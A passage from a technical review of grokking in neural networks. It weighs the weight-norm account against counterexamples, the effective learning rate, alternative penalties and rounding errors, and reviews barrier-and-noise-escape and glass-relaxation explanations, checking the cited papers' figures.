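The norm also affects how far a training step turns the weight vector. A step of length 0.1 turns a vector of length 10 by about half a degree, and a vector of length 100 by a tenth as much. The effective learning rate measures the size of an update relative to the weights. For a network whose outputs do not depend on the scale of its weights, it is η/‖w‖² under gradient descent, because the gradient also shrinks as the weights grow, and η/‖w‖ under Adam.

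Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, argue that this ratio, not the norm alone, causes grokking. They trained a transformer without LayerNorm on 20% of the addition table modulo 117 for a million steps, using many combinations of η and λ. They let the norm change freely in some runs and periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm in others. The rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently, while the others needed strong weight decay to do so. Among the networks with a free norm, η mattered more than λ.

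This comparison shows that a network can grok without a sustained fall in its norm below the starting value. But rescaling keeps the weights from growing, which both limits the size of the scores and raises the effective learning rate, so the comparison cannot show which of these two effects was responsible.

Another experiment by Lyle and colleagues is cleaner because it changes the learning rate at a nearly constant norm. They trained networks at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps, and then raised it. Raising it to 0.01 soon led to generalization, but raising it to 0.001 did not. The larger increase also changed which hidden units were active on the training examples, a sign that the network was learning new features. The norm alone therefore does not determine when a network groks.

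These networks had LayerNorm, so the effective learning rate is a natural measure for the weights that feed into it. It works badly for the clamped feedforward networks, which had no LayerNorm. Their slowest setting at η = 0.008 had a norm of 71.0, and their fastest at η = 0.001 had a norm of 46.4. The first setting's η/‖w‖ was therefore about five times higher, but it took 11 times as long to grok. If the effective learning rate were the only cause, the first setting should have grokked faster. A network needs updates large enough to change its features, but the clamp must also slow grokking in some other way, and the size of the scores is the best-supported candidate.

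Large updates are not sufficient for generalization either. When Lyle and colleagues added LayerNorm and kept rescaling the weights to a fixed norm, the networks failed to generalize at all. LayerNorm made the inputs to the attention mechanism too large, so attention focused too sharply and became hard to train, and the fixed norm prevented training from correcting this. Applying weight decay to LayerNorm's own scale parameters restored generalization.

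### Equal norms, different delays

If the norm alone determined when grokking happens, networks with the same norm at every step would grok at the same time. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, while studying the activity in a transformer's last hidden layer. Spectral entropy measures how evenly that activity spreads over its possible directions, from 0 when it lies along one direction to 1 when it is equal in all of them. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, spectral entropy fell below about 0.61 before test accuracy rose, by 1,020 steps on average.

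To interfere with this fall, they replaced each example's hidden activity during training with a mixture of 90% its own and 10% another example's. The mean time to grokking rose from 14,360 steps to 19,420. In 30 more runs with mixing, they also rescaled the weights so that their norm followed that of the ordinary runs. Of these runs, 28 grokked, after a mean of 22,664 steps. This is 8,304 steps later than without mixing, a delay that a difference in norm cannot explain.

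Truong and colleagues conclude that the fall in entropy, rather than the norm, is the main driver of grokking, but the experiment supports only the part about the norm. Mixing gives the network partly wrong information about every example, which could slow learning regardless of the entropy. They acknowledge that it may also disturb the gradients, Adam's running averages and the attention mechanism. They also say that mixing kept the entropy from falling below the threshold, yet all ten networks in the first test grokked. If so, grokking does not require that fall. A fall in entropy is not sufficient either, since the entropy of a feedforward network on addition modulo 41 dropped from 0.76 to 0.15 while its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

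*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) offers a better-controlled comparison. Howe trained a transformer without LayerNorm on addition modulo 97, with an extra loss term that pulled together the hidden representations of chosen groups of training examples. When each group contained sums with the same answer, 22 of 30 runs generalized within 50,000 steps. When the groups were random but of the same sizes, none of 20 did. Howe also grouped pairs by the value of a − b, which is the wrong task but uses the same circular representation of the individual numbers. With this grouping, 14 of 15 runs generalized, though usually no sooner than with ordinary training.

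The extra term also raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Howe recorded the norm at each step of 15 runs with the correct groups and imposed the same values on networks trained without the extra term. None of these networks generalized, and their scores grew until the softmax probabilities were close to one. The extra term kept the probabilities lower, but it did so for the random groups too, and those networks still failed to generalize. Moderate scores may help a network generalize, but it also has to learn suitable features.

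Reversing the match gives the most direct evidence that the norm does not determine when networks grok. Howe kept the extra term with the correct groups but made the norm match, at each step, that of an ordinary run from the same starting weights. All ten networks grokked, a median of 6.6 times faster than in those ordinary runs. The main remaining difference was the pressure on the representations.

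Clamping the norm at 45 instead gave a median speed-up of 8.6 times, but both this norm and the extra term favour early generalization. Truong and colleagues found that a similar transformer grokked about nine times sooner when its norm was held 15% below its usual value, without any extra term. Howe did not test networks with the clamp alone, so the 8.6-fold speed-up does not show how much the extra term contributed.

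## Generalization that arrives without a falling norm

Researchers have reported networks that grok without weight decay and networks that grok while their weights grow. Neither would happen if grokking required the weight norm to fall. How much each case counts against the norm explanation depends on what else could still change the network after it had fitted its training data.

### Training with no weight decay

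An early explanation for grokking without regularization was sudden jumps in the training loss under Adam. Gromov (2023) showed in *Grokking modular arithmetic* that grokking requires neither Adam nor weight decay. He trained a two-layer network with quadratic activations on 49% of a modular arithmetic table, using plain gradient descent with squared loss and no regularization. The network fitted the training pairs first and generalized much later. The norms of its weight matrices began to grow as grokking began.

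The network learned the same kind of solution as the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed. The response of each hidden unit varied with each input number as a cosine wave, and squaring the sum of two such waves produces a wave that depends on the sum of the numbers. The output layer combines many of these waves so that they reinforce each other only at the correct answer. Gromov also wrote down weights that do this exactly in the limit of a very wide network. So weight decay is not needed to build this circular representation, although regularization and adaptive optimizers generally made grokking happen sooner and with less data.

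The training loss kept falling slowly during the plateau. In runs where it levelled off instead, the network went on memorizing and never grokked. This suggests that the remaining training loss drove grokking, as weight decay does in other experiments.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) repeated the result in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, using a network with 100 hidden units trained on 90% of the addition table modulo 23. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 2,000 epochs and test accuracy rose after 3,000 to 4,000, while the weight norm increased. This is a mild case of grokking, because the delay before test accuracy rose was no longer than the time the network took to fit the training data. The training loss was still about 0.06 when the network first classified every training pair correctly, and then fell toward zero.

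Kumar and colleagues explain grokking as a delayed switch between two kinds of training. The network starts in lazy training, in which its outputs change but its features hardly do, and only later enters rich training, in which it learns new features. Lyu and colleagues proved that a similar switch occurs when the initial weights are large and weight decay is weak. Kumar and colleagues argue that weight decay is only one way to cause the switch.

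They studied a regression task in which the answer is the square of one combination of D inputs. The network's initial features favour linear functions, which are useless here. Learning the task with those features takes on the order of D² examples, while a network that learns new features needs only on the order of D. With an intermediate number of examples, the network first reduced its training loss by fitting linear functions, which raised the test loss. The test loss fell later, as the hidden weights aligned with the right combination. The weight norm rose here too.

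Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. When the constant is large, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so the features change late. Grokking disappeared when they made the constant small, both on this task and in the enlarged-weight MNIST experiment from *Omnigrok*, even though the initial norm stayed the same. In a two-layer network, quadrupling the constant had about the same effect as doubling the initial weights. The initial norm therefore seems to matter in these experiments because it sets the scale of the outputs.

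Weight decay can also end lazy training. In a transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues used, raising the weight decay λ from 1 to 5 removed the delay in generalization, and raising the output multiplier from 0.5 to 1.4 then restored it. But this transformer stopped behaving like a linear model very early in training and still grokked much later, so the switch from lazy to rich training does not fully explain its delay.

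### Does regression need weight decay?

Boursier and colleagues accept that classifiers can grok without weight decay, but write that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without it. An example from Musat illustrates their reasoning. A linear model with two weights learns addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2, starting from the weights (−1, 1). Without decay, gradient descent stops at (0, 2), where the loss gradient is zero. These weights fit the example perfectly but ignore the first number and double the second, so the model would answer 10 for 3 + 5. With weak decay, the weights continue toward (1, 1), which adds correctly.

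The argument holds once the training loss is exactly zero. But the regression task of Kumar and colleagues is a counterexample to the broader claim, because its early fit was imperfect, so the loss gradient could keep changing the features. Levi and colleagues had also found delayed generalization without weight decay in linear regression with fewer weights than examples.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that generalization can arrive without a falling norm and calculate how long it takes. In their setup, each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one core feature equal to εy, and d random nuisance features unrelated to the label. The core feature determines the label exactly, but it is weak when ε is small. The model gives each nuisance feature a single weight and the core feature a product of two weights, ab. It is trained with squared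 loss on n examples.

Let θ = εab be the core feature's contribution to the correct answer, so that θ = 1 is ideal. The nuisance weights adjust quickly and fit whatever they can of the labels. If d is smaller than n, they can account for only about a fraction d/n of the squared labels. The remaining error slowly increases a and b. When these start out equal and there is no decay, θ follows approximately

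dθ/dt = 2ε(1 − d/n) θ(1 − θ).

The time it takes to grow from θ₀ to a level θ₁ is

t = ln[θ₁(1 − θ₀) / (θ₀(1 − θ₁))] / (2ε(1 − d/n)).

The wait is long if the core feature is weak, if it starts with little weight, or if the nuisance features can fit nearly all the labels. The proof covers the limit of many examples, with ε small compared with 1 − d/n. Simulations with 400 examples agreed with the predicted times.

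With 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01, 95% test accuracy requires θ to reach 0.83. If θ starts at 0.01, the formula gives a wait of about 3,100 time units. Using only the nuisance features, the model can classify about 99.9% of the training examples correctly, while test accuracy stays near 50%. But its squared training error is still about a tenth of that of a model that always outputs zero, and reducing it further requires the core feature.

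The weight norm rises from about 3.3 after the early fit to 12.9 at 95% test accuracy, because a weak feature needs large weights. The nuisance weights shrink over the same period, from a norm of 3.0 to 0.5, but the growth of a and b outweighs this. Weight decay makes the wait longer, whereas the norm account predicts that it makes the wait shorter. At λ = 0.0001, the formula gives a wait of about 3,900 time units, and above roughly 0.00017, the model never reaches 95%.

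If there are more nuisance features than examples, the nuisance features fit the labels exactly. The core feature then keeps growing only if there is weight decay, and if the feature is weak, decay shrinks it to zero instead. These results match the claim by Boursier and colleagues that an exact early fit ends learning without regularization. The model's results contradict their account when the early fit is good enough for high training accuracy but not exact.

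The theorem is consistent with this because it assumes that the loss has upward curvature of at least c in every direction off the zero-loss set. Gradient flow at a training loss of L can then travel at most √(2L/c) before it stops. For L = 0.05 and c = 1, this is only about 0.3. In the example above, half the mean squared error is also about 0.05 after the early fit, but a and b each still have to grow from 1 to 10. This growth starts near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat, and the theorem's assumptions exclude saddle points from the surface where the drift takes place. The training loss falls throughout the growth, so the model doesn't cross a barrier.

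Whether regression can grok without decay therefore depends partly on the definition of grokking. It can if high training accuracy or a low training loss is enough, as in most experiments, but not if the training loss must first be exactly zero.

### Generalizing while the norm rises

Two ways to stop the norm from falling are to remove weight decay and to reward the network for large weights. Golechha (2024) did the latter in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, training a three-layer ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images from initial weights eight times the usual size. In the ordinary run, the norm fell and the network grokked. When Golechha subtracted 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the squared norm from the loss, the network still grokked, but its norm kept rising.

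Truong and colleagues describe this experiment as having no weight decay, but they list AdamW with λ = 0.01 in the settings. The reward can still outweigh the decay, because Adam enlarges very small gradients. With PyTorch's default settings, the reward would increase a weight with no other gradient by about 0.04η of its size per step, while decay would reduce it by 0.01η. The result is strong evidence that the total norm need not fall, even in a network without LayerNorm.

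Golechha's experiment is weaker evidence that the norm has no effect. Golechha found the size of the reward by manual search and reports one such setting. In a similar experiment on film reviews, without the reward, the norm fell as the network generalized. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) also describes an MNIST experiment, with 200 examples and cross-entropy loss, in which generalization came entirely from the decay of the norm, whichever optimizer was used. So even on one dataset, the cause of generalization can depend on the loss and the training settings.

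Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report rising norms in transformers trained partly by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network's output probabilities. They first trained the teacher on addition or subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked, then trained the student on the same operation modulo 107. The student generalized with as little as 20% of the table, with or without weight decay, while its norm rose.

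When Singh and colleagues trained networks on 30% of the table without a teacher, those with weight decay grokked and those without it did not within 15,000 iterations. They conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential. This is true of distillation, but the teacher supplies information that a network normally has to learn from the data. Their comparison provides little evidence about what ends the plateau in ordinary training, except that weight decay helped.

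### Drift under other penalties

Weight decay favours a small Euclidean norm, but some tasks require a different kind of simplicity. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with either of two other penalties. The ℓ1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values and favours solutions with many zero weights. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values and favours low rank. Networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 grokked under each penalty, and weaker penalties or lower learning rates lengthened the delay. With the ℓ1 penalty, the network generalized even though its Euclidean norm increased.

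Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the data require a + 2b = 2. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, 0.89, is (0.4, 0.8). An ℓ1 penalty moves the weights from there to (0, 1), which also fits the data. The sum of absolute values falls from 1.2 to 1, while the Euclidean norm rises from 0.89 to 1. If the correct rule uses only the second feature, the model generalizes better as its Euclidean norm grows.

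As with weight decay, the speed of this drift is proportional to the learning rate η and the penalty strength β. If the training loss doesn't constrain a weight, an ℓ1 penalty moves it toward zero by ηβ per step, whatever its size. A weight that starts at w therefore reaches zero after about |w|/(ηβ) steps. Under weight decay, the number of steps needed to shrink a weight to a given size grows only with the logarithm of its starting size.

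Notsawo and colleagues prove a more general result for penalties of many kinds. If the training loss falls steeply enough near the starting point, the network first fits the data close to where it started. The penalty then comes within a small tolerance τ of its lowest value among perfect fits after a number of additional steps of order

D²/(ηβτ),

where D is now the distance from the weights after the fit to the best solution. They state this as the exact number of steps required, but their proof sketch only supports it as a number that is enough. Weight decay in linear regression is faster, since its delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/τ. Still, the result shows that the inverse scaling in learning rate and penalty strength is not specific to the Euclidean norm.

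Whether the drift leads to generalization depends on the penalty. Notsawo and colleagues trained a linear model to recover a sparse set of true weights from few examples, and with an ℓ1 penalty it eventually did. Weight decay also caused a late, abrupt change in the test error, but the model did not generalize, whatever the size of its initial weights.

In deeper linear networks, gradient descent recovered sparse or low-rank solutions without any explicit penalty. This is an example of implicit bias, a tendency of the training method to favour some fits over others. In classification, an implicit bias can also replace weight decay. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so its gradient keeps changing the direction of the weights, generally toward a larger margin relative to their size, while the norm grows.

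This allows a weaker form of the norm account. Suppose doubling all the weights multiplies the scores by four, and training raises the norm from 10 to 20 and the smallest lead of a correct answer from 1 to 16. Scaled back to a lead of 1, the final network has a norm of only 5, half the original norm. The norm needed for a given lead has therefore fallen, even though the raw norm has risen. This weaker account does not explain the experiments with squared loss, which sets fixed targets for the outputs.

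For Adam, the implicit bias may involve another norm. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) analyses modular addition using gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest single weight, to imitate Adam's bias. This makes the problem easier to study, but it assumes that Adam behaves as if it had such a penalty.

A network's structure can also matter when the norm is the same. According to Truong and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues found that a sparse subnetwork generalizes faster than a dense network with an equal norm. Similarly, in Howe's matched runs, extra pressure on the representations sped up grokking without changing the norm.

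### Rounding errors

Some networks may fail to grok without weight decay because of the computer's limited precision. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops the network from lowering its loss just by enlarging its weights.

As the scores grow, rounding can reduce the gradients of training examples to zero, as it did for some examples in Truong's high-norm runs. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the correct score exceeds every other score by about 17. If every training example loses its gradient, learning stops, which the paper calls softmax collapse. So a network that fails to grok without weight decay might still have grokked in exact arithmetic.

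The argument also explains the delay differently. The network keeps scaling up its weights as long as this lowers the combined loss, and training does little else until weight decay balances that growth. To test this, *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* uses an optimizer called ⊥Grad, which removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights. Networks trained this way generalize without the usual delay.

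But better arithmetic does not always make weight decay unnecessary. Singh and colleagues replaced softmax with StableMax, whose terms grow linearly instead of exponentially when scores are large. Their networks grokked after about 6,000 iterations instead of the usual 10,000 or so, though networks trained with neither weight decay nor a teacher still failed. Rounding can also make networks generalize sooner, as it appeared to do in Truong's clamped networks.

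### What remains of the norm account

Truong and colleagues answer these counterexamples by limiting their claim: the weight norm controls the timing of grokking where it sets the scale of the network's function, but may not under LayerNorm, with other penalties, or on tasks whose solutions have no characteristic norm. The output-multiplier experiments of Kumar and colleagues support the idea that scale matters. But Gromov's and Golechha's networks had no LayerNorm, so their weights did affect the scale of their outputs, and they still generalized as their norms rose. The limited claim can explain why the norm changes the speed of grokking, but it does not make a falling norm necessary.

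Weight decay is still necessary in some settings. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, a linear classifier that grokked with a weight penalty did not generalize within a million epochs without it. When the training data are already fitted exactly, or rounding has removed the gradient, the training loss can no longer move the weights, but weight decay can. The norm account therefore sufficiently explains grokking in networks where decay leads to a low-norm solution that generalizes. It fails as a general explanation because a small remaining training loss, another penalty or the optimizer's own bias can produce the same delay.

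## The first-order account: two states, a barrier and escape by noise

A barrier between two states could keep a network on the plateau whether its norm falls or rises. Rubin and colleagues calculate the two states but not how a network moves between them. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) studies that movement in a simpler network.

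### Two states in a noisy network

Rubin and colleagues add random noise to every training step and continue until the network reaches equilibrium. At equilibrium the weights still move, but the probability of finding them at any given setting no longer changes and does not depend on where training started. Settings with low loss and small weights are the most probable.

In their main example, a two-layer student network learns from a fixed teacher function. The teacher has a weight vector v of length one, and its answer to an input x is

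v·x + ε[(v·x)³ − 3(v·x)],

with ε = −0.3. The student has N hidden units, each with its own weight vector w. The order parameter is the overlap between a unit and the teacher, Φ = w·v. At an overlap near zero the unit has learned nothing about the teacher, and near 1 or −1 it has found the teacher's direction.

For wide networks with many inputs, Rubin and colleagues derive how probable each overlap is. Up to a constant,

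−ln p(Φ) = d [Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π) g (b − 2cg)²], where g = Φ²/(1 + 2σ_w² + 2Φ²).

Here d is the number of inputs, and σ_w²/d is the variance each hidden weight would have without any data. b and c measure the student's remaining error on the linear and cubic parts of the teacher's output. The first term penalizes large weights, and the second favors weights that reduce the remaining error.

Both terms start out proportional to Φ², and for a small overlap the cost is larger. As the overlap grows, the unit begins to fit the cubic part as well, so the reward catches up. It levels off at still larger overlaps, where the cost wins again. The result can be three valleys, one at zero and two near ±1. Which of them is deepest depends on

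u = n²σ_a²/(σ_n⁴dN),

where n is the number of training examples, σ_n² is the variance of the training noise, and σ_a²/N is the variance of each output weight without data. Below a critical value of u, about 30.2 when ε = −0.3, the valley at zero is the favoured one. At the critical value the valleys near ±1 become equally deep, and the student starts to learn the cubic part.

Rubin and colleagues tested this with n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and σ_a² = 8/700. With these values, u reaches 30.2 when the noise variance falls to 0.18. They trained ensembles of 200 networks at noise variances between 0.1 and 0.3, and the cubic part began to appear at about the predicted point. An infinitely wide network with fixed features would need roughly 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

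Doubling the number of examples or halving the noise variance quadruples u. Halving the width doubles u if σ_a² stays the same. Training time does not appear in u. Since a network in equilibrium no longer depends on its starting point, the theory cannot describe a delay. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) likewise compares how strongly the data favour each state and attributes the timing to the optimizer.

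The calculation also removes the difference between training and test error. To get a solvable formula, Rubin and colleagues replace the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs, so the student has no examples to memorize. Their second example, modular addition, has the same limitation because it uses the whole table for training. There the error falls by 30% as the noise variance goes from 0.227 to 0.175, but it is measured on pairs the network has seen.

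They therefore ran another experiment with only 600 examples and a stronger cubic part, ε = −1.2. This time they drove the transition by reducing the width from 2,800 units to 700, and trained 50 networks at each width for seven million epochs. Extra valleys appeared in the distribution of overlaps as the width fell. In the narrowest networks, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply. So the transition and a delay can occur in the same networks. The experiment doesn't show that the networks spent the delay behind a barrier, because slow growth of the overlap could produce the same curves.

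### A barrier that can be calculated

Ersoy and Wiesner study deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in sequence. The output is linear in the input but nonlinear in the weights, and this nonlinearity is enough to create separate states.

The simplest case has three layers with one weight each. Their product s should equal σ, the strength of the relation between input and answer. For a given product, the weights have the smallest norm when all three are equal to s^(1/3), which makes the squared norm 3s^(2/3). The loss with weight decay is then

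V(s) = ½(s − σ)² + (3λ/2)s^(2/3).

Suppose the network starts near s = 0, where it has learned nothing, and each weight has a small value x. Compared with the loss at zero, learning lowers the error term by about σx³, while the penalty rises by (3λ/2)x². A square is larger than a cube for small x, so the loss goes up at first. It peaks at about x = λ/σ, or s = (λ/σ)³, and the height of the peak is

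(3λ/2)(λ/σ)² − σ(λ/σ)³ = λ³/(2σ²).

Doubling λ therefore raises the barrier eightfold. With two layers, the corresponding penalty is λs, which grows no faster than the gain from learning, so there is no barrier.

The approximation holds for small λ. In general, the top of the barrier and the learned state are the two solutions of

s − σ + λs^(−1/3) = 0.

Solving this for σ = 0.8 gives the following values. The last column is the loss of the learned state minus the loss at s = 0, so a negative number means learning is favourable.

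| λ | Top of the barrier (s) | Height above s = 0 | Learned state (s) | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 | 0.767 | −0.282 |
| 0.1 | 0.0020 | 0.0008 | 0.687 | −0.197 |
| 0.2 | 0.0166 | 0.0064 | 0.557 | −0.087 |
| 0.32 | 0.0925 | 0.0285 | 0.343 | +0.020 |

The two states have equal loss at λ = (σ/2)^(4/3), which is 0.295 here. The learned state disappears at λ = 3(σ/4)^(4/3), which is 0.351, where the barrier and the valley behind it merge. This is a first-order transition with λ as the control parameter and s as the order parameter.

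The barrier also produces hysteresis, meaning that the final state depends on the direction from which λ was approached. If an experimenter trains a network at a small λ and then raises λ slowly, the network keeps what it has learned until λ reaches 0.351, even though forgetting would lower the loss once λ passes 0.295. If the experimenter raises λ beyond 0.351 and then lowers it again, a network without noise stays at s = 0 however small λ becomes, because the barrier shrinks but vanishes only at λ = 0.

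Ersoy and Wiesner measured part of this loop in a network with two features of strength 0.9 and 0.8. As they changed λ in small steps, the test error jumped at λ = 0.42 and 0.36. These values are close to 0.411 and 0.351, where the two learned states should disappear according to the formula.

Their barrier calculation is less reliable. For σ = 0.8 and λ = 0.32, they give the barrier top as s = 0.41 and its height as 0.003. But s = 0.41 does not solve their equation, since the left side comes to 0.04 instead of zero. The correct values, shown in the table, are s = 0.0925 and a height of 0.0285. They also call the learned state the global minimum at this λ, but the formula gives it a higher loss than s = 0.

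### Trapped networks and their escape

Mini-batch training has noise of its own, because each step uses a random sample of B examples. The variance of the sampled gradient is proportional to 1/B. If the noise behaves like heat in a physical system, its temperature T is proportional to η/B, and the average time to cross a barrier of height E follows the Arrhenius law, familiar from chemical reactions:

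τ = τ₀ exp(E/T).

Leaving a metastable state in this way is called activated escape, and the waiting time is very sensitive to the noise. If E/T is 5, the exponential factor in the waiting time is about 150. Halving η doubles E/T to 10 and raises the factor to about 22,000.

To test this, Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately trapped networks. They trained a three-layer network with two hidden layers of ten units on 512 examples. They first used a λ high enough to erase one or both features, then lowered λ and continued training with η = 0.08 and B = 64, over 50 random seeds. A network with fresh random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. One that started with only the stronger feature learned the other abruptly after about 5,500 epochs. Networks that started with neither feature needed more than 7,000 epochs to learn the first and more than 10,000 in total to learn both.

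These runs show that the starting point can change the learning time by a factor of several hundred at identical settings. It is harder to say whether they show escape over the calculated barrier, partly because the value of λ is uncertain. Ersoy and Wiesner give it as 0.32 in the text and 0.03 in a figure caption. According to the formula, at 0.32 a network that has learned only the stronger feature is already in its best state, so learning the weaker one would raise the loss. At 0.03, learning the weaker feature would lower the loss, but the barrier is only 0.00002.

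A second experiment measured how the escape time depends on noise. Ersoy and Wiesner kept λ = 0.32 and B = 64 and used five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005. The law predicts that the logarithm of the escape time is linear in B/η, and a straight line fitted the five averages with R² = 0.991, where 1 would be perfect. This is less decisive than it looks, because an escape time proportional to 1/η, with no barrier, would still give R² = 0.91 for the same learning rates. The data favour the exponential law over that alternative, but since B never changed, they test only the effect of the learning rate and not that of the combination η/B.

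Ersoy and Wiesner estimate a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05 from the slope of the line. This is 50 times their printed value and about five times the corrected one. They attribute the gap to the many other directions in weight space, along which the loss may curve differently at the barrier and in the valley. But in their formula, these directions multiply the escape time by a factor that does not depend on the temperature. This factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so it cannot explain the larger barrier. The error might instead lie in how they converted η/B to a temperature. They used the total gradient noise over all the weights, but only the noise along the escape route pushes the network over the barrier.

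In the runs with 512 examples, the trapped networks learned late but did not show the early fit to the training set that defines grokking. A network that lacks a feature makes errors on its training set too, and the training and test errors were both high during the wait and both fell at the end.

Ersoy and Wiesner came closer with a training set of only 25 examples, at λ = 0.0025 and η = 0.1. The network again started with one feature. Its training error quickly reached a plateau, and its test error reached a higher one. After about 1,500 epochs both dropped and the gap nearly closed. The training error never approached zero because a linear network cannot memorize noisy answers. Ersoy and Wiesner take this as a sign that grokking does not require memorization. They suggest that a network with many features could appear to have memorized the data when it had learned some features and was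 stuck on the rest. That is possible, but the networks that grok modular addition get every training example right before the plateau begins, and a network missing such a feature would still get some wrong.

### Can mini-batch noise cross the barrier?

The run with 25 examples may not have involved an escape, because the batch size was 64, larger than the training set. If every step used all 25 examples, the gradient had no sampling noise, and plain gradient descent cannot climb a barrier without noise.

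It can still produce a plateau. Past the top of the barrier, each small weight grows according to

dx/dt = σx² − λx,

which is very slow when x is small. With σ = 0.8 and λ = 0.0025, the top lies at x = 0.003. Weights that start at 0.01 are already beyond it, but at η = 0.1 they would take about 1,500 steps to grow to a noticeable size. A small remnant of the second feature in the starting weights would therefore be enough to explain the delay. The barrier itself is only about 10⁻⁸ high at this λ.

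Even with small batches, gradient noise differs from thermal noise because its strength depends on the weights. In a product of three weights, the gradient for one weight is the error multiplied by the other two. When all three are near zero, the gradient and its noise are also near zero, so the noise is weakest where the network is trapped and escape depends on it. Rubin and colleagues avoid this problem by adding noise of constant strength to every weight.

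Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, proved a strong result of this kind for deep linear networks that fill in a partly observed matrix. The rank of a solution corresponds to the number of features it uses. For small enough λ and η, mini-batch training can jump from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one, but has zero probability of jumping back. The jump down can happen because the random samples occasionally come mostly from a few columns of the matrix for so long that weight decay erases the others. Once a feature has nearly vanished, the pull of weight decay on it is stronger than any pull from the data.

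Ersoy and Wiesner describe escapes from fewer features to more, the direction that Wang and Jacot's theorem rules out. The theorem does not strictly apply to these escapes, because the task is different and λ = 0.32 is not small. But Wang and Jacot expect upward jumps to be impossible for squared-error losses generally. They also argue that treating mini-batch noise as thermal noise at a constant temperature, as the Arrhenius law does, is inadequate here, since it would allow jumps in both directions.

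Their result doesn't rule out another kind of noise-driven generalization. In a small experiment, Wang and Jacot trained a three-layer network to complete a 2 × 2 matrix with one missing entry. The network first found a rank-2 solution that fitted the known entries but got the missing one wrong. Around step 2,000, under strong noise and strong weight decay, it jumped to rank 1. When training continued with weaker decay and a lower learning rate, copies taken before the jump got the missing entry wrong, and copies taken after the jump got it right. This resembles grokking more closely than the escape from zero does, because the network moves from a solution that fits the data to a simpler one. But Wang and Jacot warn that the average wait for such a jump can be extremely long. In a similar test, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, while all five four-layer networks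 did.

Many grokking experiments have no mini-batch noise. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, and their networks still generalized. Without mini-batch noise the temperature is zero, and the Arrhenius law gives an infinite wait. The sampling noise on which Ersoy and Wiesner rely therefore cannot be the general cause. This does not exclude every form of escape, because Adam can produce erratic steps without sampling noise.

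### A glass instead of a barrier

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, object to the first-order account on other grounds. They looked for a barrier in a transformer that groks and found none.

A barrier between two states can be a rise in the loss, or it can exist because the intermediate weight settings are so rare that a network seldom finds them. Zhang and colleagues measured this rarity using entropy, defined as the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that have a given training loss and test accuracy. An entropy barrier would appear as a dip in volume between the memorizing and the generalizing settings.

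Random sampling would almost never find the rare settings, so they used a method from physics called Wang–Landau molecular dynamics. It moves the weights about like particles and records which combinations of loss and accuracy they reach. The more often the weights reach a combination, the harder the method pushes them away from it. Eventually they reach all combinations about equally often, and the strength of the push needed to achieve this gives the entropy.

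Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer of the kind Nanda and colleagues used, with half of a table modulo 67 as training data. The sampler needed about 6,000 GPU hours for addition alone. The network groks both x + y and the harder x² + y, but in neither case did the entropy dip or the training loss rise between memorization and generalization. As the training loss fell, the test accuracy with the largest volume changed without a jump. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the memorizing state is not metastable and that grokking is not a first-order transition.

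They compare grokking instead to the formation of glass. A liquid that cools slowly has time to crystallize, but if it cools quickly, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement. That arrangement then relaxes extremely slowly, even though it has no single large barrier to cross. Similarly, they suggest, fast training lowers the loss before the network can find the much more numerous generalizing solutions, and small gradients then slow its progress. At low training loss, ordinary runs with AdamW did lie far from the settings with the largest volume. When Zhang and colleagues held the weight norm at 30, which removes most of the delay, the runs stayed close to those settings.

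They also built an optimizer, WanD, that uses the sampling method to push the network away from training losses it has already visited. With WanD, the network generalized on modular addition in about 2,000 steps, roughly as fast as with AdamW, and with almost no gap between fitting and generalizing. There was no weight decay, and the weight norm rose to about 175. This is another case of generalization at a high norm, although WanD is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable as the network generalizes.

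The missing barrier is limited evidence against the first-order account because the energy Zhang and colleagues measured is the training loss alone, without the weight penalty. In the three-layer example, the penalty creates the entire barrier. Without the penalty, the loss ½(s − σ)² falls steadily from s = 0 to s = σ. Their method would therefore find no loss barrier in that model either, even at a λ where the trap exists.

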